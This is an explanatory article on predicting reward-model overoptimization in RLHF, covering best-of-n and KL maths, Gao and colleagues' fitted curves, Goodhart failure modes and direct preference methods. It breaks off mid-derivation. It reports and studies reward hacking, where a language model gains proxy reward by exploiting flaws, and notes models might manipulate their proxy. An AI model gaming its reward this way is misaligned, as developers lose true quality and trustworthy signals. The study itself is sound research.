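# Can reward-model overoptimization be predicted before it happens?

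## Proxy rewards, true rewards and what an early warning would be

Developers of language models want outputs that people would judge to be good, such as accurate summaries and helpful answers. Because human judgment is slow and expensive, they train a second model, the reward model, to imitate it. They then adjust the language model until its outputs earn high scores from the reward model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) still counts it among the central methods for steering large models. The score is a proxy reward, a substitute for the quality that the developers care about. For mathematics and programming, developers often use an automatic check, such as a set of tests that code must pass. This is also a proxy, because code can pass its tests without doing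 its job.

Proxy reward and true quality usually rise together at first, but with more optimization the proxy reward can keep climbing while true quality levels off and then falls. Researchers call this decline overoptimization and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The turning point is the amount of optimization at which true quality is highest, and a developer who knew it beforehand could stop there. Developers can see the proxy reward at every step, but it shows no obvious change at the turning point, and each measurement of true quality takes additional resources. The question is therefore whether evidence gathered before the turning point can predict where it will be.

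### From comparisons to a score

Training a reward model starts with pairs. A person reads two outputs written for the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model is typically a language model with an added final layer that produces a single number, so it gives each output a score *r*. A standard formula for paired contests, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

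$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores mean even odds. A one-point lead means a 73% chance that a person picks A, and a three-point lead means 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so scores have no natural zero. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which introduced the best-known curves for this problem, shifts every reward model's scores so that the starting model's outputs average zero.

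Developers usually check a reward model by holding back some comparisons and counting how often the higher score goes to the output that people chose. This check is useful but limited, because the held-back comparisons involve the same sort of outputs as the training comparisons, while optimization is meant to produce different outputs that score higher. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), therefore distinguishes a reward model that fits the preference data well from one that also remains reliable when used as an optimization target.

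Any study of the decline also needs a "gold reward" to stand in for the true reward. It may come from human ratings, an exact check, or a larger reward model whose scores are treated as correct. The last option makes thousands of measurements practical, but it leaves out any mismatch between what the labelers chose and what people wanted, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge of their own setup.

### Two ways to optimize, and a way to measure how much

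The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-*n* sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged. The developer draws *n* outputs for a prompt, scores them and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that for WebGPT, a question-answering system that browsed the web, best-of-64 beat the version trained by reinforcement learning. Best-of-*n* also suits experiments, because one batch of outputs can be used to estimate the results for many values of *n*. If the experimenter ranks *N* outputs from worst to best by proxy reward, the output at rank *k* has the highest proxy reward in $\binom{k-1}{n-1}$ of the $\binom{N}{n}$ possible groups of *n*. Weighting each output's gold reward by the fraction of groups in which it ranks highest, then summing, gives the average gold reward of best-of-*n* for every *n* up to *N*.

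Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The model writes an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This repeats many thousands of times. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model, so that training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

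where $\pi$ is the model under training, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is calculated by sampling outputs from the optimized model, dividing each output's probability under that model by its probability under the starting model, and averaging the natural logarithms of these ratios. The unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7. If a developer keeps sampling from the starting model until an output lands in the top 1% by proxy reward, every output that can still appear becomes 100 times as likely as before, so the KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

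Best-of-*n* does something close to picking from the top 1/*n* of outputs, which suggests a KL divergence of about log *n*. The usual formula is slightly lower:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The derivation starts by giving each output a rank *u* between 0 and 1 according to its proxy reward. Under the starting model, every rank is equally likely. The best of *n* draws has a rank below *u* with probability $u^n$, so the density of its rank is $n u^{n-1}$. For the best of *n* draws, the average logarithm of that density is log *n* plus (*n* − 1) times the average of log *u*, which is −1/*n*.

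Many studies plot their curves against the square root of the KL divergence, here called the optimization distance, *d*. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change (shifting a bell curve twice as far quadruples the divergence), so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance.

| *n* | KL divergence (nats) | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
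| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 |

Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 adds only about four nats, so best-of-*n* suits weak optimization and reinforcement learning is used for stronger optimization. In OpenAI's early work on summarization and similar tasks, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula gives an upper bound on the KL divergence and not, in general, the exact value, a correction that much of the literature left out. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 earns the higher reward. Best-of-*n* soon outputs 1 almost every time, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 for *n* = 1,000 and grows without limit. The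 formula is accurate when *n*² times the probability of the most likely single output is far below one, so that the same output rarely turns up twice in a batch. Paragraph-length answers will often meet that condition, but one-word answers will not, and a curve plotted against the formula would then overstate how much optimization had taken place.

A nat of KL divergence also means something different in reinforcement learning than in best-of-*n*. During training, a model can drift in ways that add to the KL divergence but affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal and add few nats. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for similar gains. They warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods, though it works well within one method.

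### The summaries that got worse

The pattern was already clear in 2020, when Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. They hired about 80 contractors to compare pairs of summaries, trained a reward model on the choices, and then used reinforcement learning to train the summarizer to score well on that model. With moderate optimization, people preferred the resulting summaries to the ones the original posters had written.

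To test how far they could optimize, the team then trained a series of summarizers with different KL penalties, where a weaker penalty allows stronger optimization, and asked the contractors to evaluate the results. As optimization increased, the reward model's scores kept rising, while people's ratings rose, flattened and then fell. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* gives an example from the most strongly optimized end of the series, based on a post by a 28-year-old man asking whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. An ordinary summary began "28yo guy would like to get into gymnastics". The over-optimized summary, which the reward model scored highly but no contractor would have picked, began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and went on to demand a change of "policy" and add an insult.

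In that account, the best samples had roughly the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human-written reference summaries. Quality therefore peaked about where the scores were leaving the range of human writing. That fits the idea that a reward model fails once its inputs become unfamiliar, although a single study of one task cannot establish a rule. The researchers found the peak by optimizing past it and asking people to judge the summaries.

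### Noise and unfamiliar ground

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways a proxy can fail under optimization. Two matter most here because they have very different consequences for forecasting.

In regressional failure, the proxy equals true quality plus random error, and selecting for a high proxy reward partly selects for lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone: tall players tend to be better, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best one. The size of the disappointment is easy to calculate in the simplest case. If quality *X* and error *Z* are independent, both follow bell curves and both average zero, then

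$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \text{proxy} = p] = p \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

When quality and error have equal variances, an output with a proxy reward of 4 has an expected quality of 2, and one with a proxy reward of 6 has an expected quality of 3. The proxy gain is twice the real gain, but expected quality still rises with proxy reward. Noise of this kind can therefore make optimization improve quality less than the proxy suggests, but it cannot make expected quality start to fall. Because the gold reward did fall in their experiments, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors had some other distribution or a different kind of failure occurred.

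They mainly suspect extremal failure, in which optimization pushes outputs into a region where the old relationship between proxy and quality no longer holds. In their example, suppose longer answers were better throughout the comparisons used to train the reward model. The reward model then gives higher scores for length without limit, although extra words stop helping past some point. (The summarizers of 2020 drifted the same way. The contractors tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models converged on the maximum length allowed.) Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two kinds of extremal failure. In the first, the proxy was always a simplification, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, and optimization moves beyond the range where the simplification is accurate. In the second, the proxy was correct in the region where people tested it, but the world works differently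 elsewhere, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

More data on typical outputs helps predict failures caused by noise. An experimenter can measure how much the proxy and gold rewards disagree on those outputs and estimate the coming shortfall. But typical outputs may contain no trace of an extremal failure. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and says extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply as optimization grows. Whether real reward models fail sharply or gradually is an empirical question, and it matters because a gradual failure bends the curve early enough for someone to notice.

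### What would count as a warning

Papers on overoptimization use "predict" for several activities, some of which involve no prediction. The most common is describing a finished curve. A researcher runs the optimization past the point where the gold reward starts to fall, measures that reward throughout, and fits a formula. A close fit reveals something new about the shape of the decline, but it doesn't predict the decline, because the formula was fitted to data that already included it.

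Predicting a new run from similar runs is a genuine forecast. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines one version of this forecasting problem for reward hacking, in which a model gains proxy reward by exploiting a flaw in the proxy instead of doing the task. The goal is to predict the onset of hacking, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled outputs exploit the flaw. The forecaster may study earlier runs in the same training environment and sample from the starting model, but may not see any training updates from the new run. The forecast must be a probability distribution over steps because repeated runs with identical settings reach the onset at different times.

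Extrapolating beyond the tested range is also a forecast. It uses evidence from the same system under weaker optimization. For example, researchers could fit a formula to best-of-*n* results up to *n* = 1,000 and use it to predict the result at *n* = 60,000. This doesn't require data from similar runs, but it assumes that no new effect appears between those two values of *n*.

Detecting a decline that has already begun is different from predicting one. A developer can have people rate a sample of outputs at intervals during a training run and notice when the ratings drop. The turning point has passed by then, but detecting the decline can still save a project because the developer can return to an earlier saved version of the model.

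The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction's *Early warning system* defines such a system as one that lets people take "timely action" before a hazardous event. Applied to reward models, this means a warning must come before the true reward starts to fall, with enough time left to stop the run, strengthen the KL penalty, or collect fresh comparisons and retrain the reward model. It may use only information available when it is issued, which rules out a threshold or formula that the researcher chose after seeing where the curves turned. If human ratings take a week to arrive and the run will pass its turning point in two days, a warning based on those ratings will come too late, even if it is correct.

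An early warning must also produce few false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 training runs would pass their turning point within the planned budget. A signal that catches 9 of them but also goes off in a fifth of the 90 healthy runs produces 18 false alarms, twice the number of correct ones. A developer who stopped at every alarm would abandon a lot of good training. At the extreme, one could warn that any imperfect reward model will fail if someone optimizes hard enough against it. That may well be true, but it doesn't help a developer decide at which step to stop.

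## The fitted curves of 2022 and what they predicted in advance

In 2020, OpenAI's summarization team used human ratings to find where summary quality peaked as optimization increased. Finding a formula for such peaks takes many more measurements, with reward models of different sizes and many amounts of optimization, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model's scores, called the gold reward, in place of human ratings. They trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one and optimized against the imitations. They could then measure whole curves of gold reward against optimization and check whether the early part of a curve predicts the rest.

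### A reward model in place of the raters

The experiment used the same setting as InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model for following written instructions. InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters, supplied the gold reward. The main language model had 1.2 billion parameters and had already been trained on human-written demonstrations. It generated pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold reward model picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers reserved 10,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used up to 90,000 to train each proxy. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, after the researchers dropped two smaller proxies that did little better than chance.

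The answer with the higher gold reward always won the comparison, however narrow the margin. Human raters are less consistent, so the setup lacks one source of error that real reward models have. This labeling method also makes the proxies overconfident, because the labels don't record which comparisons were close. The researchers corrected for this by rescaling each proxy's scores to match the gold model's own probabilities. They also scaled the gold reward to have a standard deviation of one, so a gold reward of 0.5 means half a standard deviation above the starting model's average.

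They then optimized against each proxy, once with best-of-*n* and once with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They recorded the gold reward along the way but never trained on it. They set the KL penalty to zero in all but one experiment.

Every reward model in the study, gold or proxy, had the same GPT-3 architecture, so a proxy may share some of the gold model's mistakes, and the gold reward cannot reveal the mistakes they share. In the 2023 conference version of the paper, Gao and colleagues add that the setup gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. The 3-billion-parameter proxy may therefore look safer than it is, partly because it resembles the 6-billion-parameter gold model.

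### Two formulas

Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward rose and then fell. For best-of-*n*, this formula fitted the curves well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

For reinforcement learning, the researchers needed a different one:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here *R* is the gold reward and *d* is the optimization distance, the square root of the KL divergence. The coefficients α and β are numbers fitted to the data, with separate values for each method and each proxy. (This β has nothing to do with the β that set the strength of the KL penalty earlier.)

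Roughly, α measures how much the optimization helps and β how quickly that benefit fades. In best-of-*n*, α is the initial slope of the curve, and each further unit of distance lowers the slope by 2β. In terms of KL divergence, the formula is α√KL − β·KL. The gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence and the loss with the KL divergence itself, so if β is positive, the loss eventually exceeds the gain. In reinforcement learning, α is the gold reward at *d* = 1, where the logarithm is zero. Beyond that point the logarithm grows slowly, so the curve has a long rise and a gradual decline.

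The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right near the starting model. As *d* approaches zero, −log *d* grows without limit, so the curve starts with an infinite slope. Gao and colleagues knew this and tried two alternatives. Replacing log *d* with log(1 + *d*) makes the initial slope finite, but the resulting formula extrapolated substantially worse. Replacing log *d* with a power of *d* adds a third coefficient, the exponent γ, and the best fits put γ close to zero. For small γ, $d^\gamma$ is approximately 1 + γ log *d*, so the power law nearly reduces to the logarithmic formula. The researchers found both of their original formulas by trying candidates on the data, not by deriving them from a theory of how reward models fail.

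### Where the curves turn

A curve reaches its highest point where its slope is zero. The slope of the best-of-*n* formula is α − 2β*d*, so the turning point is

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}$$

and putting that distance back into the formula gives the height of the peak:

$$R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}\left(\alpha - \frac{\alpha}{2}\right) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

The gold reward peaks at a distance of α/2β. One of the paper's captions mistakenly gives this value as the maximum gold reward, but α is reward per unit of distance and β is reward per unit of distance squared, so α/2β is a distance.

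For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log *d* − β. Setting it to zero gives log *d* = α/β − 1, and therefore

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = d^*\left(\alpha - \beta\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right)\right) = \beta d^*$$

Because the ratio α/β sits in an exponent, a modest error in it can move this turning point a long way.

The following example uses invented coefficients, with α = 0.6 for both methods, β = 0.12 for best-of-*n*, and β = 0.25 for reinforcement learning.

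| | Best-of-*n* | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Turning point, *d* | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| KL divergence there | 6.3 nats | 16.4 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | 5.0 | 11.0 |

With these numbers, best-of-*n* peaks at about 1,400 draws, but the peak is broad. The formula gives a gold reward of 0.69 for 64 draws and 0.70 for 60,000, so a developer who missed the best *n* by a factor of twenty would lose less than a tenth of the gain. The gold reward falls back to the starting model's level at twice the peak distance for best-of-*n* and at *e* times the peak distance (about 2.7 times) for reinforcement learning.

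### How much the formulas predicted

The best-of-*n* formula held up on data collected after it was fitted. Gao and colleagues chose the formula and fitted its coefficients when they had data only up to *n* = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to *n* = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They call the result "a true advance prediction", and the phrase is justified because they could not have adjusted the formula to fit results that did not yet exist.

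The test could also have exposed a wrong formula. With the invented coefficients above, the best-of-*n* formula predicts that the gold reward falls from 0.75 at *n* = 1,000 to 0.70 at *n* = 60,000, while a logarithmic curve that matches it at *n* = 10 and *n* = 1,000 predicts a rise to 0.80. But the extrapolation was shorter than the sixtyfold increase in draws suggests, because *d* rises only from 2.4 to 3.2, or about 30%. And if a proxy's gold reward had already started to fall by *n* = 1,000, the formula predicted how the decline would continue, which is useful but is not advance warning of the decline.

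The evidence for reinforcement learning is weaker. The researchers again fitted the coefficients to the low-KL part of each run and compared the extrapolated curve with the rest. But this time they had seen all the data before choosing the formula, as the 2023 version of the paper states. They had also rejected rival formulas partly because those extrapolated poorly on these runs, so they could learn little from the chosen formula extrapolating well on them. A fair test would need new runs, with the formula fixed beforehand.

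A third result is that α and β changed smoothly with proxy size, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, the researchers could use the same α for every proxy, so only β varied with size. Larger proxies had smaller β, so their curves peaked later and higher. In principle, a developer could train a few small reward models, measure their curves, extrapolate β to a larger model and calculate its turning point before starting the expensive run.

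Gao and colleagues use the fitted trends to calculate the peak gold reward at different proxy sizes, but they do not report leaving out a size and predicting its curve from the others. Because the trend is smooth, there is good reason to expect such a forecast to work between the sizes they tested. Forecasts beyond those sizes are conjecture, and Gao and colleagues warn that the trends may break down if models become able to manipulate the proxy.

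### What would not fit a curve

The proxy reward was easy to measure but harder to predict than the gold reward. In best-of-*n*, its curve against *d* bent slightly, enough that a straight line did not fit well. The formulas that worked for gold rewards did no better. When fitted to the early part of the proxy curve, they consistently underestimated the proxy reward later on. The researchers left the proxy reward's behavior to future work, so the 2022 formulas can forecast the gold reward but cannot dependably forecast the gap between the two.

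Training on more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, as expected, but α and β did not follow as clean a trend with the amount of data as they did with proxy size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, and repeating the data barely helped. Guessing gives an average loss (the error that training tries to reduce) of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced this to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. Larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to get past the threshold, but according to the 2022 version of the paper, this contradicted other results inside OpenAI and may be a quirk of the setup. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gives a later formula for the joint effect of data and optimization.

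The researchers suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of model size and amount of training data. If so, measuring that loss, which takes little compute, could replace the optimization run. They found only weak evidence for this hypothesis.

Individual prompts did not follow the average curve. In the paper's example, a 12-million-parameter proxy reward model selected among answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

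| *n* | Answer with the highest proxy reward | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that won't stay full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

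The gold reward rises, falls below zero and rises again. A developer who watched only this prompt would conclude that optimization had failed at *n* = 100 and recovered by *n* = 3,000. Averaging over many prompts removes these jumps, so the formulas predict only the average, not which answers will go wrong. The last row also shows that the gold reward model was an imperfect measure of the truth, since it scored the pothole higher even though the correct answer is a sponge.

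### Larger language models

If the turning point depended only on the reward model, a developer could find it with a small language model, using less compute, and then apply it to a large one. Gao and colleagues found some evidence that the turning point does not depend on the language model's size. They optimized language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger model began with better answers and gained less from optimization, but both reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same for both. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

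This surprised the researchers, who had thought a more capable model might find the proxy's flaws sooner. They suggest that the larger model mainly imitates the human demonstrations better and doesn't optimize harder against the reward model. But they tested only two sizes, one five times the other, which is not enough to establish a trend, and they list a fuller study as future work.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested language models of four sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on creative writing. The reward models were also language models, which compared two stories and picked the better one. When the reward models reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, the largest language model reached its highest gold reward after about 130 training steps and the 4-billion-parameter model after about 320. The two smallest peaked near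 the end of the run, at around step 460. When the reward models gave only a verdict, larger language models reached higher gold rewards and did not show this early decline.

The results could be consistent, because Raychev and colleagues measured steps and Gao and colleagues measured KL divergence. A larger model could reach the same turning point in KL divergence after fewer steps. But in the 2022 experiment, the larger model had a lower KL divergence after the same number of steps, which counts against this explanation. The two studies also used different training algorithms, tasks and types of reward model. For now, a developer who found the turning point on a small model should not assume that a larger one will still be safe at the same step.

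### The KL penalty and the limits of KL as a yardstick

In the 2022 experiment, the KL penalty, which developers add in the hope of preventing overoptimization, only stopped the run sooner. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty using a language model and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. With a strong penalty, the model settled at a shorter distance, where it earned the same gold reward as an unpenalized model at that distance. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold.

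This would make forecasting easier, since one curve would serve for every penalty. The researchers caution that the result may depend heavily on the training settings, and other sources disagree with it. The 2025 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (a different work from the statistical review of the same name) describes a stronger penalty as reducing overoptimization at a given KL divergence but requiring more training steps.

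The form of the penalty can also affect the results. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), runs that periodically replaced the starting model in the penalty with the current model did better than both runs with a fixed penalty and runs that weakened the penalty on a matching schedule. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), runs with an ordinary KL penalty improved reliably only close to the starting model, while a method that kept outputs similar to the reward model's training data avoided overoptimization at larger KL divergences. The gold reward therefore depends on more than KL divergence. A fitted curve applies only to the training method used to produce it, and a developer who changes the regularization needs to measure the curve again.

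The problem is worse between best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for similar gains. Best-of-*n* always samples from the starting model, so doubling the number of draws adds only about 0.7 nats. Reinforcement learning builds each update on the last, so if the updates add up steadily, *d* grows in proportion to the number of steps, and doubling the steps quadruples the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues observed roughly this growth and also used it to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model between rounds. A developer who found a turning point at 6 nats with best-of-*n* and stopped a reinforcement-learning run there could lose much of the available improvement.

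Proxy reward is a better basis for comparing the two methods. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward and then reached a higher peak in gold reward.

### What α and β might mean

Gao and colleagues interpret the coefficients through the regressional and extremal failures described earlier. With bell-curve noise, the expected gold reward is a fixed share of the proxy reward, *c* = Var(*X*)/(Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*)), where *X* is quality and *Z* is error. The rest of an output's gold reward is uncorrelated with its proxy reward. For bell curves, this also makes it independent, so it still averages zero among outputs chosen by their proxy reward. The average gold reward of the chosen outputs is therefore *c* times their average proxy reward, whatever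 the selection method, and it cannot start to fall while the proxy reward is still rising.

Raising the average of a bell curve by *m* standard deviations produces a KL divergence of *m*²/2 nats. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the average proxy reward therefore rises by √2·*d* standard deviations, which is a straight line in *d*. The gold reward follows a shallower straight line, with an α term but no β term.

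On this reading, noise shows up as the difference between the slope of the proxy reward and α. If the proxy reward rose by 1.0 per unit of distance and α were 0.6, the missing 0.4 would be the part of the proxy gain that went into selecting lucky errors. This shortfall should be predictable from ordinary held-out comparisons. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, worked out the relation between a reward model's accuracy and *c* for bell curves. It simplifies to

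$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{c}$$

so a reward model that agrees with the gold reward on 75% of pairs should deliver half of the improvement it appears to deliver.

Real reward models did not follow this line. Wen and colleagues trained ten of them on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped, then used each in turn as the gold reward for the others. Best-of-*n* produced almost no decline with one gold model, but with another the gold reward fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, even where the proxies were about as accurate as in the first case. Accuracy on typical outputs may indicate how much of the gain is real, but it did not predict whether the gold reward would decline.

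In the 2022 version of the paper, Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to extremal failure, the breakdown on unfamiliar outputs, and they take its smooth decrease with proxy size as a sign that larger reward models are more robust. The 2023 version keeps the interpretation of α but omits the one for β. If the original interpretation is right, forecasting is harder, because both turning-point formulas need β, and β would reflect behavior that is hardest to see in typical outputs.

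Noise alone can also cause a decline if it is heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve. An extreme proxy reward then usually comes from one huge error, and the output's quality is ordinary. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, simulated best-of-*n* with up to 65,536 draws and errors independent of quality. Quality rose throughout with bell-curve errors, but with two common types of heavy-tailed error it usually peaked at around 100 to 1,000 draws and then declined, much as in the experiments with real reward models.

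However, Kwa and colleagues prove that when heavy-tailed errors of this sort are independent of quality, ever stronger selection brings quality back to the starting average but not below it, because a better output is at least as likely to reach the selection threshold as a worse one with the same error. A gold reward below the starting model's level therefore suggests something other than independent noise, and both 2022 formulas go below that level if *d* is large enough. Kwa and colleagues also examined the scores of two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails, which makes huge random errors a less likely explanation for those models. Extremal failure remains the better guess about β, but the fitted curves cannot confirm it, since a heavy-tailed error and a breakdown on unfamiliar outputs can look the same until the gold reward drops below its starting level.

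## Whether the curves carry over to other methods, data sizes and tasks

Gao and colleagues measured their curves on one set of prompts, with one family of models and two optimization methods. If the coefficients α and β carried over to a new project, a developer could calculate the turning point before training began. If only the shape of the formula carried over, the developer would have to measure the gold reward at several points early in the new run, fit α and β to those measurements, and extrapolate to find the turning point.

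In their 2022 study, Gao and colleagues mention that results for WebGPT looked similar, but they leave proper tests in other settings to future work. Researchers have since found the same rise and fall with other training methods, larger gold models and different tasks, though they have rarely checked whether the turning point could have been calculated beforehand.

### Training without a separate reward model

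Developers can also train a language model directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model. The idea comes from the KL-penalized objective for reinforcement learning, which has a known solution. With a penalty of strength β, the best possible model gives each output *y* a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \text{constant}$$

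so a language model's probabilities imply a reward for every output. The implied reward is high if training has made the output much more likely than it was at the start. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known method of this kind, puts the implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the language model until they match people's choices. The constant cancels in that formula.

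Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that this kind of training also leads to overoptimization, even though it never uses a reward model to score new outputs. They trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, and tried seven penalty strengths for each combination of model size and method. Their gold reward was a win rate, the share of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the penalty was weak, most runs of the largest model did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse.

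Rafailov and colleagues fitted the 2022 reinforcement-learning formula to the win rates. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, which suggests that the shape carries over. But a quadratic in *d*, the shape of the 2022 formula for best-of-*n*, fitted about as well. These data therefore can't show which of the two formulas applies, although the formulas disagree about how quickly quality falls after the peak. The researchers also used results from both sides of the peak, so the fit was not a forecast.

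The decline in these methods may also have a different cause, which is that training can move probability to answers nobody has judged. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the starting model gives the first two equal probability. The data compare those two answers twice, and each wins once. DPO then requires only that the trained model keep their probabilities equal. The model could give them 50% each, or 1% each with 98% on the third answer, which nobody has judged. In a toy problem, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, and that repeated DPO runs with the same settings gave noisy results. If language models behave the same way, two runs with identical data and settings could have different turning points.

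Measurements that are easier to collect didn't help predict quality either. With DPO and SLiC, how accurately the implied rewards predicted people's choices had little or no relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The training loss predicted the win rate no better. Gao and colleagues' tentative link between held-out loss and robustness therefore does not seem to extend to direct methods.

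The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to it and showed little or none with IPO. This resembles the 2022 finding that larger reward models are more robust, but here the language model is also the reward model, so the experiment can't separate the effects of making each one larger.

### How the peak grows with the number of comparisons

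Gao and colleagues found no clean trend in α and β when they varied the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* does report a clean trend in the height of the peak. The researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons that it had labelled. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and calculated the gold reward of best-of-*n* for values of *n* up to 8,192, where the KL divergence is about 8 nats.

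They propose that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL budget, the largest KL divergence that the developer allows. The smaller quantity sets the limit. While *K* is smaller, more optimization can help. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, only more data can help, and it helps slowly, since doubling the data adds just 0.7 to log *M*.

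The law comes from a simplified model of the problem. There is a large pool of possible outputs, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes any given output a suitable answer with probability *p*. Someone chooses *M* pairs to compare without knowing the rewards or the prompt. The starting model also knows nothing about the rewards, so its outputs average μ. The researchers prove that no method of using the comparisons can gain more than

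$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof bounds the gain twice, once using *K* and once using *M*. For *K*, it uses a general inequality: the average of any quantity *f* under the optimized model is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the starting model. Let *f* be *t* times an output's gold reward above μ, where *t* is any positive number. Because the rewards follow a bell curve, the logarithm is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$, so

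$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

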